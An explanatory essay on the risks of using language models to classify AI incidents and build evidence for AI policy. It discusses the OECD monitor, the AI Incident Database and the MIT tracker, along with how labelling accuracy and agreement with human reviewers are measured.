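# Risks of using language models to build the evidence base for AI policy

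## Where language models enter the evidence for AI policy

Governments deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence need to know which harms AI systems cause, how often, what researchers have learned about them and what may come next. Most of this evidence comes from text such as news stories, research papers and company announcements. No team of analysts could read more than a fraction of it, so some organisations that compile evidence for policymakers now use language models for part of the reading. Language models, which products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on, are AI systems that produce text and can also summarise, search, sort or label documents.

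Language models can help build the evidence base for AI policy in three kinds of task. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may later matter to policy; a model might go through thousands of articles and pick out fifty for an analyst to look at. Literature mapping means finding, screening and sorting research to show what it covers and where little exists; a model might read abstracts and decide which papers to include. Incident classification sorts reports of AI incidents by type of harm, severity or cause. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Incident classification is the easiest of the three tasks to follow from start to finish, because the organisations behind two of the main projects publish their methods.

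### From a news story to a chart

At a summit in 2023, world leaders asked for a series of reports to give them an evidence base for decisions about AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest one, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One of its charts plots the monthly number of reported events involving AI "content generation", a category that includes deepfake pornography, and the number has risen markedly since 2021. The chart supports the claim that reported incidents of crimes involving AI-generated content are rising, although systematic data on the frequency and severity of these crimes remain limited.

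The numbers come from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated news feed run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those covering the same story into "events".

One example of an item in such a count is an entry dated 5 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan. The scammer sent AI-generated pictures to an 81-year-old man and asked for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the pictures as fake and stepped in before the man lost anything.

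A story like this can become part of a statistic only if Event Registry first tags it as being about AI. Language models then make the decisions, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, and the models then do the same for the individual articles. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in the rest of the record, such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It also checks whether the story is new or belongs with an existing entry. The OECD lists no step at which a person reviews an entry.

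Careful readers could disagree about each of those choices. The Miaoli entry is labelled an "incident", although the harm was "narrowly averted" according to the model's printed reason. Under the OECD's definitions an incident leads to harm, so a careful human reader could well have called this one a hazard. Duplicates are also hard to judge. On 4 December the monitor listed two entries about bitcoin falling below $50,000 on fears that AI would break its cryptography, and they appear to describe the same event.

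An event appears in this chart only if its record gives the AI system's task as "content generation". Both the Miaoli scam and an entry about AI-enabled fraud across all of Brazil have this label, so each adds one to the count, even though losses from the Brazilian fraud are estimated at up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

People make the last choices, such as whether to plot counts or shares, and these matter too. Bengio and colleagues plot the number of events, but the OECD notes on the monitor's front page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A chart of shares could therefore look rather different, though the OECD's remark is about incidents in general, not content generation alone. The method behind the curve has also changed. Before November 2024 the monitor used older machine-learning techniques, which the OECD documents separately, and its staff are now relabelling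 the older entries with the new method. Until they finish, a line that starts in 2021 may combine the output of two different methods.

### A count made by people, sorted by a model

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of incidents that outside contributors submit, mostly from press coverage. Human editors decide whether each submission qualifies and combine reports of the same event into one incident.

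The AI Incident Database's editors use a broader definition of an incident than the OECD does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so the failed scam in Miaoli would clearly qualify. The paper also describes cases that no definition settles. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record that as one incident or as one per family, and nobody can say precisely when it began or ended.

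The OECD monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database (2026). The monitor showed about 19,660 entries in early December, while the database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, says the database's manual process produces better records but adds them more slowly and skews towards English-language media and prominent cases.

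The same report gives the AIID's yearly totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Other publications reuse the AIID's figures. For example, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the series, taken from a previous AI Index, with a warning that the counts for past years keep changing.

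People decided what counted as an incident for those totals. The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to help show which kinds of harm are increasing. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tracker's original design. The model reads all the reports on an incident, writes a summary, identifies the harms and assigns the incident to categories. In a second request, the model scores the severity of each harm. This request includes only structured facts about the harm, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to wrong labels. The tool stores a short reason with every decision so that people can look up why an incident was classified as it was.

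A label is the category or score that a person or a model gives to an item, and a taxonomy is the fixed set of categories to choose from. One of the tracker's taxonomies has seven broad domains of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use. Another follows the European Union's AI Act and has four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The choice of taxonomy limits what any later chart can show, because a harm without its own category is counted under a similar one.

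Booth (2026), in the Time magazine article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, uses both kinds of figure. The 50% annual growth in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 comes from the AIID's own count. The eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious actors using AI depends on the tracker's model having put the right incidents in that category, in both the early and later years. The two figures look alike, but Booth tells readers that a language model did the sorting and that nobody had yet fully validated it.

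### How to tell whether the labels are any good

Researchers usually test a model against a gold set, which is a collection of items that people have carefully labelled. The MIT group did this on a very small scale in 2026, with two reviewers and ten incidents. Comparing the model's labels with the gold set gives two basic measures. Precision is the share of items the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of items belonging to the category that the model found.

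Suppose 1,000 AI-related events arrive in a day, and 20 of them are true incidents according to the gold set. The model labels 25 events as incidents, and 15 of those labels are right. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, because it missed five.

It would be tempting to report plain accuracy instead. The model made 15 mistakes (ten false alarms and five misses) in 1,000 decisions, so it was right 98.5% of the time. But a model that rejected every single event would score 98%, and it would be useless. This happens whenever the thing one is looking for is rare, and AI incidents are rare in the news. The OECD reports that about 1,000 events a day yield around ten entries. (It also gives an average of 30 a day on the same page. The lower figure fits better with the AI Index, where the monitor's six-month average is 326 incidents a month.)

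Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the task. An official who wants a few solid examples of voice-cloning fraud needs precision and can tolerate missed cases. In horizon scanning, recall matters more, because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while missing a signal may have much more serious consequences. Anyone who wants to publish a count has to worry about both.

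Recall is also much harder to check. Readers can go through the monitor's published entries and see how many deserve their labels, but estimating recall requires reviewing the events that the model discarded. Even perfect recall would only mean that the model had found every relevant event in the feed. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that the rise in the numbers partly reflects closer media attention to AI. The OECD likewise regards its entries as a subset of all incidents and hazards worldwide.

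### Who relies on the results

The OECD built its monitor for policymakers. Its stated goal is to track incidents and hazards in real time and to provide an evidence base for AI policy discussions. When the OECD announced the first version, it went further and promised real-time evidence to support "policy and regulatory decisions". That version also had a checkbox for showing only future threats, so the monitor has overlapped with horizon scanning from the start. The hazard category still overlaps with it loosely. In early December 2026, the entries included public warnings about AI by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and by Bill Gates, each counted as one hazard.

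The OECD's own analysts also use the data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. According to the OECD, the July 2026 preliminary report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI references the monitor. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, has welcomed the OECD's work on tools that help to identify incidents and inform governments. This shows that legislators regard the tools as a legitimate source, though not that any particular law is based on the data.

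The MIT tracker has a smaller but similar audience. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), Time magazine and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) have used the tracker's output to report incident trends, the IFRC in its *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). That report covers harmful information in humanitarian crises and is part of the IFRC's best-known report series, which is designed to drive policy change.

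Both publications came out in the first two months of 2026, well before the MIT group published its pilot validation study at the end of June. The tracker's developers had disclosed the problem. In 2025 Mylius asked readers to treat the patterns as illustrative until further checks were complete, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* carries a similar caution that trends are indicative and need validation through further analysis. But a caution on a project's website does not control how people use a number once someone has copied it elsewhere.

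### What report writers and safety institutes disclose

The *International AI Safety Report* relies on labels made by language models for at least its chart of content-generation events. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases such as the AIID and the OECD monitor rather than from systematic measurement. They name the OECD monitor in the chart's caption but don't say that language models assign the labels.

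The writers describe how they prepared the report itself, including the roles of the writing team, outside experts and government nominees and the several rounds of review, but they mention no language model. In the acknowledgements, they thank one named person for help with quality control and formatting of citations and another for copy-editing. They may not have used language models at all, or individual authors may have used a chatbot to search or summarise papers.

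National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, also supply evidence to ministers. The UK AI Security Institute relies mainly on its own experiments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on more than 30 systems, and a UK government factsheet on it, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses. The institute's listed methods include question sets, simulated computer environments, attacks by human experts and trials with volunteers, but not horizon scanning, literature mapping or incident classification.

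The institute uses language models to grade answers in its tests. When it asks an AI system to write instructions for a laboratory procedure, a judge built on two grading models scores the instructions from 1 to 10. The institute has had some of the procedures carried out in a real laboratory to check that the scores are valid.

The institute is also indirectly connected to model-labelled incident data, because it shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The institute's published list of methods does not show that its own analysts use language models to scan for new issues, screen papers or label incidents, and the list is not evidence of what institutes in other countries do.

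## Three views on evidence built by language models

Nobody who builds these systems claims that the labels are free of mistakes, but people disagree about what has to happen before a policymaker relies on them. Some think the output is good enough to use now, provided it carries a caution. A number of statisticians and social scientists would use it only after someone has measured how often the model is wrong and accounted for that error in the result. Others hold that evidence for policy must rest on sources and judgements that an accountable person has checked, however good the model is.

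These positions overlap. For example, the MIT group behind the AI Incident Tracker publishes its labels now while working on a larger validation study. But the positions would lead to different decisions about a chart like the content-generation one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Depending on their view, an editor would print it with a caveat, ask for an error margin, or ask who had read the entries.

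### Good enough to use now

The first argument for using language models is the volume of work. The MIT tracker requires 16 judgements per incident: ten severity ratings (one for each kind of harm), three ratings of causes, and one rating each for domain, subdomain and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so rating them all once takes about 25,600 judgements, and a careful person would have to read all the reports on each incident first. The Initiative calls human review "increasingly impractical" as the number of reports grows.

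Going without the labels could also leave recurring risks unnoticed. The MIT group points to aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, where incident reports helped industry and regulators to spot such risks. "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them," Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME. His remark explains why the builders are reluctant to wait for perfect labels, but it is not an endorsement of automation, since his own database relies on human editors.

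A second argument is consistency. A model works from the same written instructions on the first incident and the last, whereas a team of people changes over the years. Even two people with identical instructions can differ. In the MIT pilot, the two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on how severe the harms were. The OECD's method uses a fixed rule, which readers can look up even if they dislike it. If three articles cover an event and the models classify two of them as hazards, the event becomes a hazard, even if a model first labelled it an incident.

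(The same rule does not always produce the same answer, though. When the MIT group ran each model three times on the same incidents, the steadiest one, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its own rating 94% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 69%.)

Models also make it possible to revise the categories later. If a government adopts a new taxonomy, records labelled by hand under the old one no longer fit, and someone has to reread them all. Mylius gives this as the second reason for building the tracker, after scale. A model can relabel the whole archive and also put databases with incompatible categories into one structure. The OECD's relabelling of its older entries is one example, and the MIT group plans to run the full AI Incident Database through a newer model with revised instructions.

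Finally, outsiders can inspect individual decisions because the model's reasons are stored, while human coders often don't record theirs. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human reviewer's. He reports that in most of these cases, the model's stated reasoning made it possible to understand what had gone wrong.

The builders claim less than their charts might suggest. Mylius warned that the patterns were only illustrative and called the tracker a "proof-of-concept". The MIT group still used that phrase in June 2026, although in the same document it concluded from its small pilot that labelling by models was "a viable approach" for scaling up. The OECD describes its entries as "a useful starting point for building the evidence base", warns of errors and omissions, and asks people not to report the monitor's information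 as the OECD's official view. However, its warning about accuracy is mostly about the news articles, and its published methodology gives no error rate for the labels that models add.

On this view, policymakers are better off with a rough, current account that anyone can inspect than with a careful one that arrives years late or never.

### Usable once someone has measured the error

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) call a classifier "a measuring instrument, not ground truth". OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, and its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Lambros and Wilson, who help to lead the project, had models sort 6,639 incidents, estimated how often the labels were wrong and corrected the counts. The published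 ranking still gives the incident data a weight of only a quarter, and a vote of practitioners the rest. Lambros and Wilson regard the data as useful but noisy, partly because it contains only incidents that reach public databases.

Social scientists had already faced the same problem when they began using machines to label speeches, advertisements and social media posts. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out the problem for economists. It starts from the label that a researcher would accept if time and money were no object, usually the one an expert would give after reading the text carefully. The model's label is a cheaper substitute. Researchers need a validation sample labelled by people to find out how large the model's errors are and where they fall.

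In examples from finance and political economy, Ludwig and colleagues changed which model did the labelling and how the instructions were worded. The estimated relationships changed in size and statistical significance, and some changed sign.

High accuracy does not solve this. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain that results can be badly biased even when more than 90% of the labels are right, because the errors are not random. Suppose a model looks for severe incidents in 1,000 English-language reports and 1,000 reports in other languages, and each group contains 200 severe cases. The model's only errors are missing half the severe cases in the other languages. With 100 errors in 2,000 reports, it is 95% accurate, but its labels would make severe incidents look half as common in the other languages as in English, when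 the true rates are equal.

In Egami and Shin's formula, the bias is the average over all items of the labelling error multiplied by the difference that the label makes to the calculation. A few errors on items where the label makes a large difference can therefore bias the result more than many errors that cancel out. Letting several models vote may reduce the number of errors, but it does not help enough, because if the models tend to mislabel the same texts, the winning label will be wrong on those texts too.

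A further risk is that researchers could choose whichever model and prompt give the result they hoped for. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, with any model and any prompt available, a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of the cases tested and a correct one in 98.9%. Even when the choice was limited to the best models, a wrong conclusion was possible in 66.5% of cases. Some influences are harder to spot. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige and changes in context shifted the labels systematically, and errors of this sort can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship in the data. The paper recommends applying the same rigour to labelling by models as to human coding and survey design.

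People who take this view are often enthusiastic about language models. Ludwig and colleagues call model labels "amplifiers" of the validation sample. Experts label a small set by hand, the model labels everything, and researchers use the items labelled both ways to work out how to correct the rest. The combined estimate is often more precise than one from the hand-labelled items alone. This doesn't require a specialist in statistical theory, since *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ready-made software for it.

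They disagree about whether people must always supply correct labels. Egami and Shin's method instead uses three or more imperfect sets of labels. It assumes that the models' errors are unrelated once the true label and the observable features of each text are taken into account. This assumption fails if some documents are hard for every model to label for reasons that those features do not capture.

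### Evidence that a person can answer for

Official bodies in Europe, South Africa and the United States have published documents with references that were wrong or did not exist. In response, George (2026) argues in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* that every reference in an AI-assisted government report should trace to a credible source. Governments could demand an audit of the references before publication, much as they demand a financial audit before publishing a budget. George reasons that an appeals court can overturn a ruling that rests on an invented case, but a made-up line in a threat assessment may not be corrected in time, because officials can act on it before anyone notices.

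George writes that "none of this means governments should categorically slow AI adoption," and she expects software to do much of the checking. She also wants trained people between policymakers and the models, particularly for documents with serious consequences. Her article covers references and summaries, not incident counts. For a chart, her standard would presumably require each bar to be traceable to the entries behind it, and each entry to a news article.

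*LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), published in the Singapore Civil Service College journal ETHOS, argues that passing a test beforehand does not justify confidence in a model's summaries, though failing one is a good reason for concern. An agency can measure how often a search for documents goes wrong, but whether a summary is good depends on what the reader needs it for, which the reader may not know in advance. For example, if a summary of someone's history leaves out that they care for a chronically ill relative, a case worker may draw the wrong conclusions about that person's time and money. The article therefore recommends that users check summaries as they work, with tools that display what the model left out.

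Koskinen (2023) makes a philosophical version of the argument in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. The paper starts from the widely accepted idea that scientists need to trust their colleagues, and not merely rely on them, because they cannot check everything their colleagues do. On this account, one can rely on a clock but can trust only someone who is accountable for what they do. That relationship is missing when a result depends on an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

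Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that scientists can use an opaque system without this sort of trust as long as its reliability is well established. That seems right for proteins, because laboratories can determine their structures independently. The argument is less reassuring for incident labels, because no laboratory can determine whether a harm was "severe", and the tests so far are small. If anything, Ortmann's argument supports the people who want to measure the error first.

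### Illusions of understanding

The broadest argument for caution comes from an anthropologist at Yale and a psychologist at Princeton. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, surveyed scientists' proposals for AI and found four roles in them. Two resemble the work in this field. An "Oracle" searches and summarises a literature that is too large for anyone to read, as in literature mapping. A "Quant" labels and analyses datasets that are too large for people to handle, as in incident classification. (The other two are a "Surrogate", which stands in for human research participants, and an "Arbiter", which judges papers and proposals.)

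All four roles promise more output and less human bias, and Messeri and Crockett think this appeal is part of the danger. Experiments show that people are more inclined to trust AI when a task seems objective, the task is difficult and the workload is high. Sorting a thousand news events a day fits that description well. People also tend to confuse knowledge they can access with knowledge they have. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In other experiments, people who looked up explanations online overestimated what they knew.

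Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could follow. People with an illusion of explanatory depth believe they understand something more deeply than they do. Those with an illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only the ones that AI tools can test. Those with an illusion of objectivity believe a tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects those of its developers and training data.

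Messeri and Crockett write about science, but their argument also applies to AI policy. An official might study a dashboard with seven domains of risk and feel well informed about AI harms without having read a single case. A language model is well suited to working out which domain is growing fastest, but somebody would have to talk to a family caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to learn how a false accusation of fraud changed their life. If attention and money go mainly to the questions that suit models, the result is what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture, which is efficient but vulnerable to a single error, as a field planted with one crop is to a single pest.

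They think better models would not remove the problem, and that more convincing ones might attract even more misplaced trust. They don't conclude that scientists should avoid AI, and they consider the risks low for routine tasks and for work that users could have done themselves, given enough time.

The psychological claims rest on experiments, but none of the experiments that Messeri and Crockett describe involved officials reading incident statistics. The monocultures were a prediction in 2024 that has since gained some support. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, cite research that documents a narrowing range of topics in science.

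Heidari and Mohseni defend a similar conclusion under assumptions that make it much harder to defend. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. Even then, they argue, the research community must be able to explain and contest its findings and must keep the skills to do so, and accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the answers mean. AI could still have a large role. People can leave many routine choices to a model if they set the standards and keep real authority to reject its output. Researchers can record a treatment that works as verified but not yet understood, as they could with lithium today. Heidari and Mohseni admit that effort spent on understanding results that already work leaves less for finding new ones.

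Labelling one incident would probably count as routine by their test, but choosing the taxonomy would not. The argument depends on what one thinks knowledge is for, so no accuracy score could refute it.

A different response focuses on institutions rather than on what individuals believe. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that an institution can accept a polished text as an established finding even if nobody involved misunderstands how the model works. A model's output may be acceptable if it is clearly marked as a lead and still includes the counterexamples and the conditions for withdrawing it. It becomes a problem when the marking is lost, as can happen when someone copies the tracker's figures.

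Some researchers have tried to work with Messeri and Crockett's warning in mind. AI wrote all but one section of the technical paper *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026). The human team treated the drafts as provisional, inspected the theorem statements and experimental logs by hand, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims that lacked full support. It would be hard to repeat that much checking for 1,600 incidents.

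### How the holders answer one another

People who worry about measurement are not very reassured when builders say that a model labels consistently. A model that applies one rule throughout may also repeat the same mistake throughout, and systematic mistakes are the ones that distort comparisons. Storing the reasons for each label doesn't settle the matter, because checking one label doesn't tell a reader how many of the others are wrong.

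The builders can reply that there may be no firm standard to measure against. If two experts with the same instructions disagree about severity, the gold set partly records how they settled their differences. The difficulty is real, but it also weakens the builders' own case, since they use the same expert labels to argue that their models are good enough.

The builders' best argument against requiring human checks is the number of judgements involved, which is 25,600. If a person had to approve each one, the record would probably be smaller and more out of date. Collections made by people, including the AI Incident Database, have slants too. A model can also sort one archive under several taxonomies, which partly answers the worry about monocultures. George's side can reply that the reason a model stores for a judgement is more output from the same model. That reason may help an investigator,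 but it can't replace the original article or a person who will take responsibility for the entry.

The difference between measuring and checking is subtler. Ludwig and colleagues' approach suggests that reading a random sample is a better use of experts' time than reading everything. Checking every published entry also wouldn't improve recall.

On the other hand, an error rate describes a whole collection, and officials often act on one item. A case worker with a faulty summary gets little help from knowing that 95% of the summaries are fine. A statistical correction can fix a total without fixing any of the individual mistakes, and it cannot help a government judge whether the category was worth counting.

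Some of this comes down to different uses. A lead for an analyst needs less backing than a figure that justifies a new law, and few people on any side would deny it. But they also disagree about matters that evidence can help to settle:

1. Does agreement with human reviewers show that the labels are correct? The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users that its model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It is unclear how much that proves when the experts themselves often differ.
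2. How do labelling errors change counts of AI incidents? Anyone who uses the charts today has to assume that the trends survive a moderate number of mistakes.
3. Can statistics correct for those errors once somebody has measured them? Lambros and Wilson, Ludwig and colleagues, and Egami and Shin all think so, under different conditions.
4. What do automated horizon scans and literature maps find, and what do they miss? A missed signal leaves no entry for a reviewer to check.
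5. Does restricting a model to supplied text stop it from inventing sources and facts? George recommends tools that tie each claim to a retrieved, linkable source. If they work well enough, human checkers will have much less to do.
6. Can AI soundly measure AI? In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and proposed changes to the instructions, and then came out on top under the revised version.

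## Does agreement with human reviewers show that labels are correct?

The tests so far don't establish that the AI Incident Tracker's labels are about as good as an expert's. MIT tells users that the tracker's model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but most of the tests are small, and in some the model had an easier target than the experts did. Even a large and fair test could easily miss a mistake that the people and the model share.

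The tests are still worth running because they show where a model does badly. In the MIT pilot, half the models did worse than chance on one of the five taxonomies, and readers could not have guessed this from the tracker's charts.

### How researchers score agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the share of items that two raters label the same way. If two people sort ten incidents into seven risk domains and choose the same domain for eight of them, their exact match is 80%.

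Like plain accuracy, exact match can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the others. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. Two annotators labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 types of response for each. The first annotator chose "Conflict of Interest Protections" for three records and the second chose it for eight, but they both chose it for only one. They still agreed about this label on 97% of the records, because neither used it for 290 of them.

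Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement (Po) with the agreement to expect by chance (Pe) if both raters used each label as often as they really did, but at random:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

By chance, the two annotators would both use the conflict-of-interest label on 3/300 × 8/300 of the records and both leave it off 297/300 × 292/300 of them. These fractions add up to a Pe of 0.964. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

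Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, which makes little sense for an ordered scale. On the EU AI Act's scale of risk, for example, confusing minimal with limited risk is a smaller mistake than confusing minimal with unacceptable risk. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a four-level scale, a disagreement of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. The formula divides the weighted total of observed disagreements by the weighted total expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1.

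Weighted kappa can give odd-looking results when there are only a few items. Suppose reviewers label nine of ten incidents high-risk and one minimal. A model also labels nine high-risk and one minimal, but picks a different incident as minimal. Exact match is 80%, while weighted kappa is −0.11. Both figures are correct, because the model got most of the labels right but showed no ability to tell the two kinds of incident apart.

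Researchers often describe kappas with a conventional scale, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The scale is the same whatever the labels are used for. "Substantial" agreement may be more than enough for a rough chart but far too low for a decision about one company.

### What the MIT pilot did

The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose ten incidents from the AI Incident Database: one from each of the tracker's seven domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately. They labelled each incident under five taxonomies, which covered severity of harm, EU risk level, causes, domain and subdomain. They had the same instructions as the model and were told to ignore anything else they knew about the incident. They then discussed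 their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each item.

Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. The Initiative suggests several reasons for the disagreement, including differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement. The reviewers' agreement with each other became the human baseline that a model should reach.

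Eight models labelled the same ten incidents, and the Initiative compared their answers with the consensus. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude: Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The others were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5.

The results depended heavily on the taxonomy. Every model comfortably beat the baseline on causes, and several beat it on severity. Most were close to it on domain, and those that fell below it on subdomain did so by about one incident. On EU risk level, however, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative weighted kappas. Across all the models and prompts tested, 43% of the errors put the risk too high and 57% put it too low, so they did not lean strongly in one direction.

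The Initiative then revised the instructions for EU risk level. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted five clarifications, which the Initiative tested one at a time and then together. With all five clarifications in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

That result came from the same ten incidents. The five clarifications were responses to disagreements with the consensus on those incidents, so some of the improvement may come from wording that happens to suit them. The human baseline still came from reviewers who had worked from the original instructions. They might have agreed with each other more often if they'd had the clarifications too.

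The Initiative recognises that reusing the incidents is a problem. It plans a larger study and will hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to test later versions of the tracker.

Chance may also have affected some of the scores. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly, but it was also the least consistent of the eight. It repeated its own ratings only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6, so its severity score might have been different on another run.

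### What ten incidents can show

Suppose a model matches the consensus on eight incidents out of ten. How far could its long-run rate of agreement be from 80%? A standard way to answer is the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of incidents (10), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the result is compatible with a model that disagrees with the experts anywhere from about 6% to about half of the time.

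Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points either way requires about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² incidents, or roughly 250. That is 25 times the size of the pilot but only about a sixth of the tracker's archive. The human baseline also needs a larger sample, because it comes from the same ten incidents and is just as uncertain.

The severity test has many more ratings, 100 in total, because each incident is scored separately for ten kinds of harm. These ratings contain less information than ratings of 100 different incidents would, because the ten scores for each incident come from the same few articles and some of them are obvious. For a voice-cloning scam, for example, almost anyone would give the lowest score to environmental and infrastructure damage.

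Picking the best of eight models on so few incidents also tends to overstate that model's accuracy. If each model labeled 60% of incidents correctly in the long run and their errors were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them got eight or more out of ten right. Real models tend to make similar errors, so the true chance would be lower, but the top score will still usually be too high.

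The MIT AI Risk Initiative is careful to treat differences of one or two incidents as noise, and it chose its preferred models by looking for patterns across several taxonomies. Its conclusion that labelling by models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" is harder to defend, because the pilot measured agreement rather than accuracy, and did so too roughly to rule out a large gap between models and humans.

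Mylius's 2025 spot-checks gave less favorable results. The model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The gap was much wider for some incidents, and Mylius traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports. Disagreements were more common for harms that depend on interpreting the text than for harms that can be counted.

The 20% and the pilot's 0.31 are hard to compare. The spot-checks compared the model with a person, didn't correct for chance agreement and had no second reviewer to provide a baseline. The 0.31 compares two people, with no model involved. Both figures could be correct for the same scale, particularly if most ratings cluster at one end, where a rating can easily be nearly right by chance. Neither figure gives much reason to rely on the severity score of any one incident. According to MIT, the live tracker also now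 rates 13 kinds of harm, three more than the pilot tested.

### An easier target for the model

Another problem is that the pilot compared the models with a consensus but compared the human reviewers with each other, and a larger sample would not fix this.

Two reviewers might each assign a yes-or-no label, such as whether an incident caused financial loss, and each be right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree in all of these cases, so their agreement rate, which becomes the human baseline, is 68%.

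Now suppose the reviewers' discussion produces consensus labels that are always correct, and a model labels 70% of incidents correctly. The model then agrees with the consensus on 70% of incidents, which beats the baseline of 68%, even though the model is less accurate than either reviewer.

Comparing the model with each reviewer separately would avoid this. The model and a reviewer are both right on 56% of incidents (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so they agree on 62%. Two reviewers agree on 68%, so the model, which is less accurate, now gets the lower score. Under these assumptions, a model can agree with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other only if it is right more often than they are.

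A real consensus won't be perfect. In this example, both reviewers are wrong on 4% of incidents, and they don't discuss these because they agree. If they settle all their disagreements correctly, the consensus is right 96% of the time, and the model agrees with it on 68.4% of incidents, just above the baseline. If they settle their disagreements no better than a coin toss would, the consensus is right only 80% of the time, and the model's agreement with it falls to 62%, below the baseline.

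So the pilot's comparison favours the model if the two reviewers had a productive discussion, and favours it less if one of them gave way. Using weighted kappa or more than two categories changes the numbers, but an individual's judgement is still a noisier target than a good consensus. A model that "meets the human baseline" in this kind of test hasn't necessarily matched an expert.

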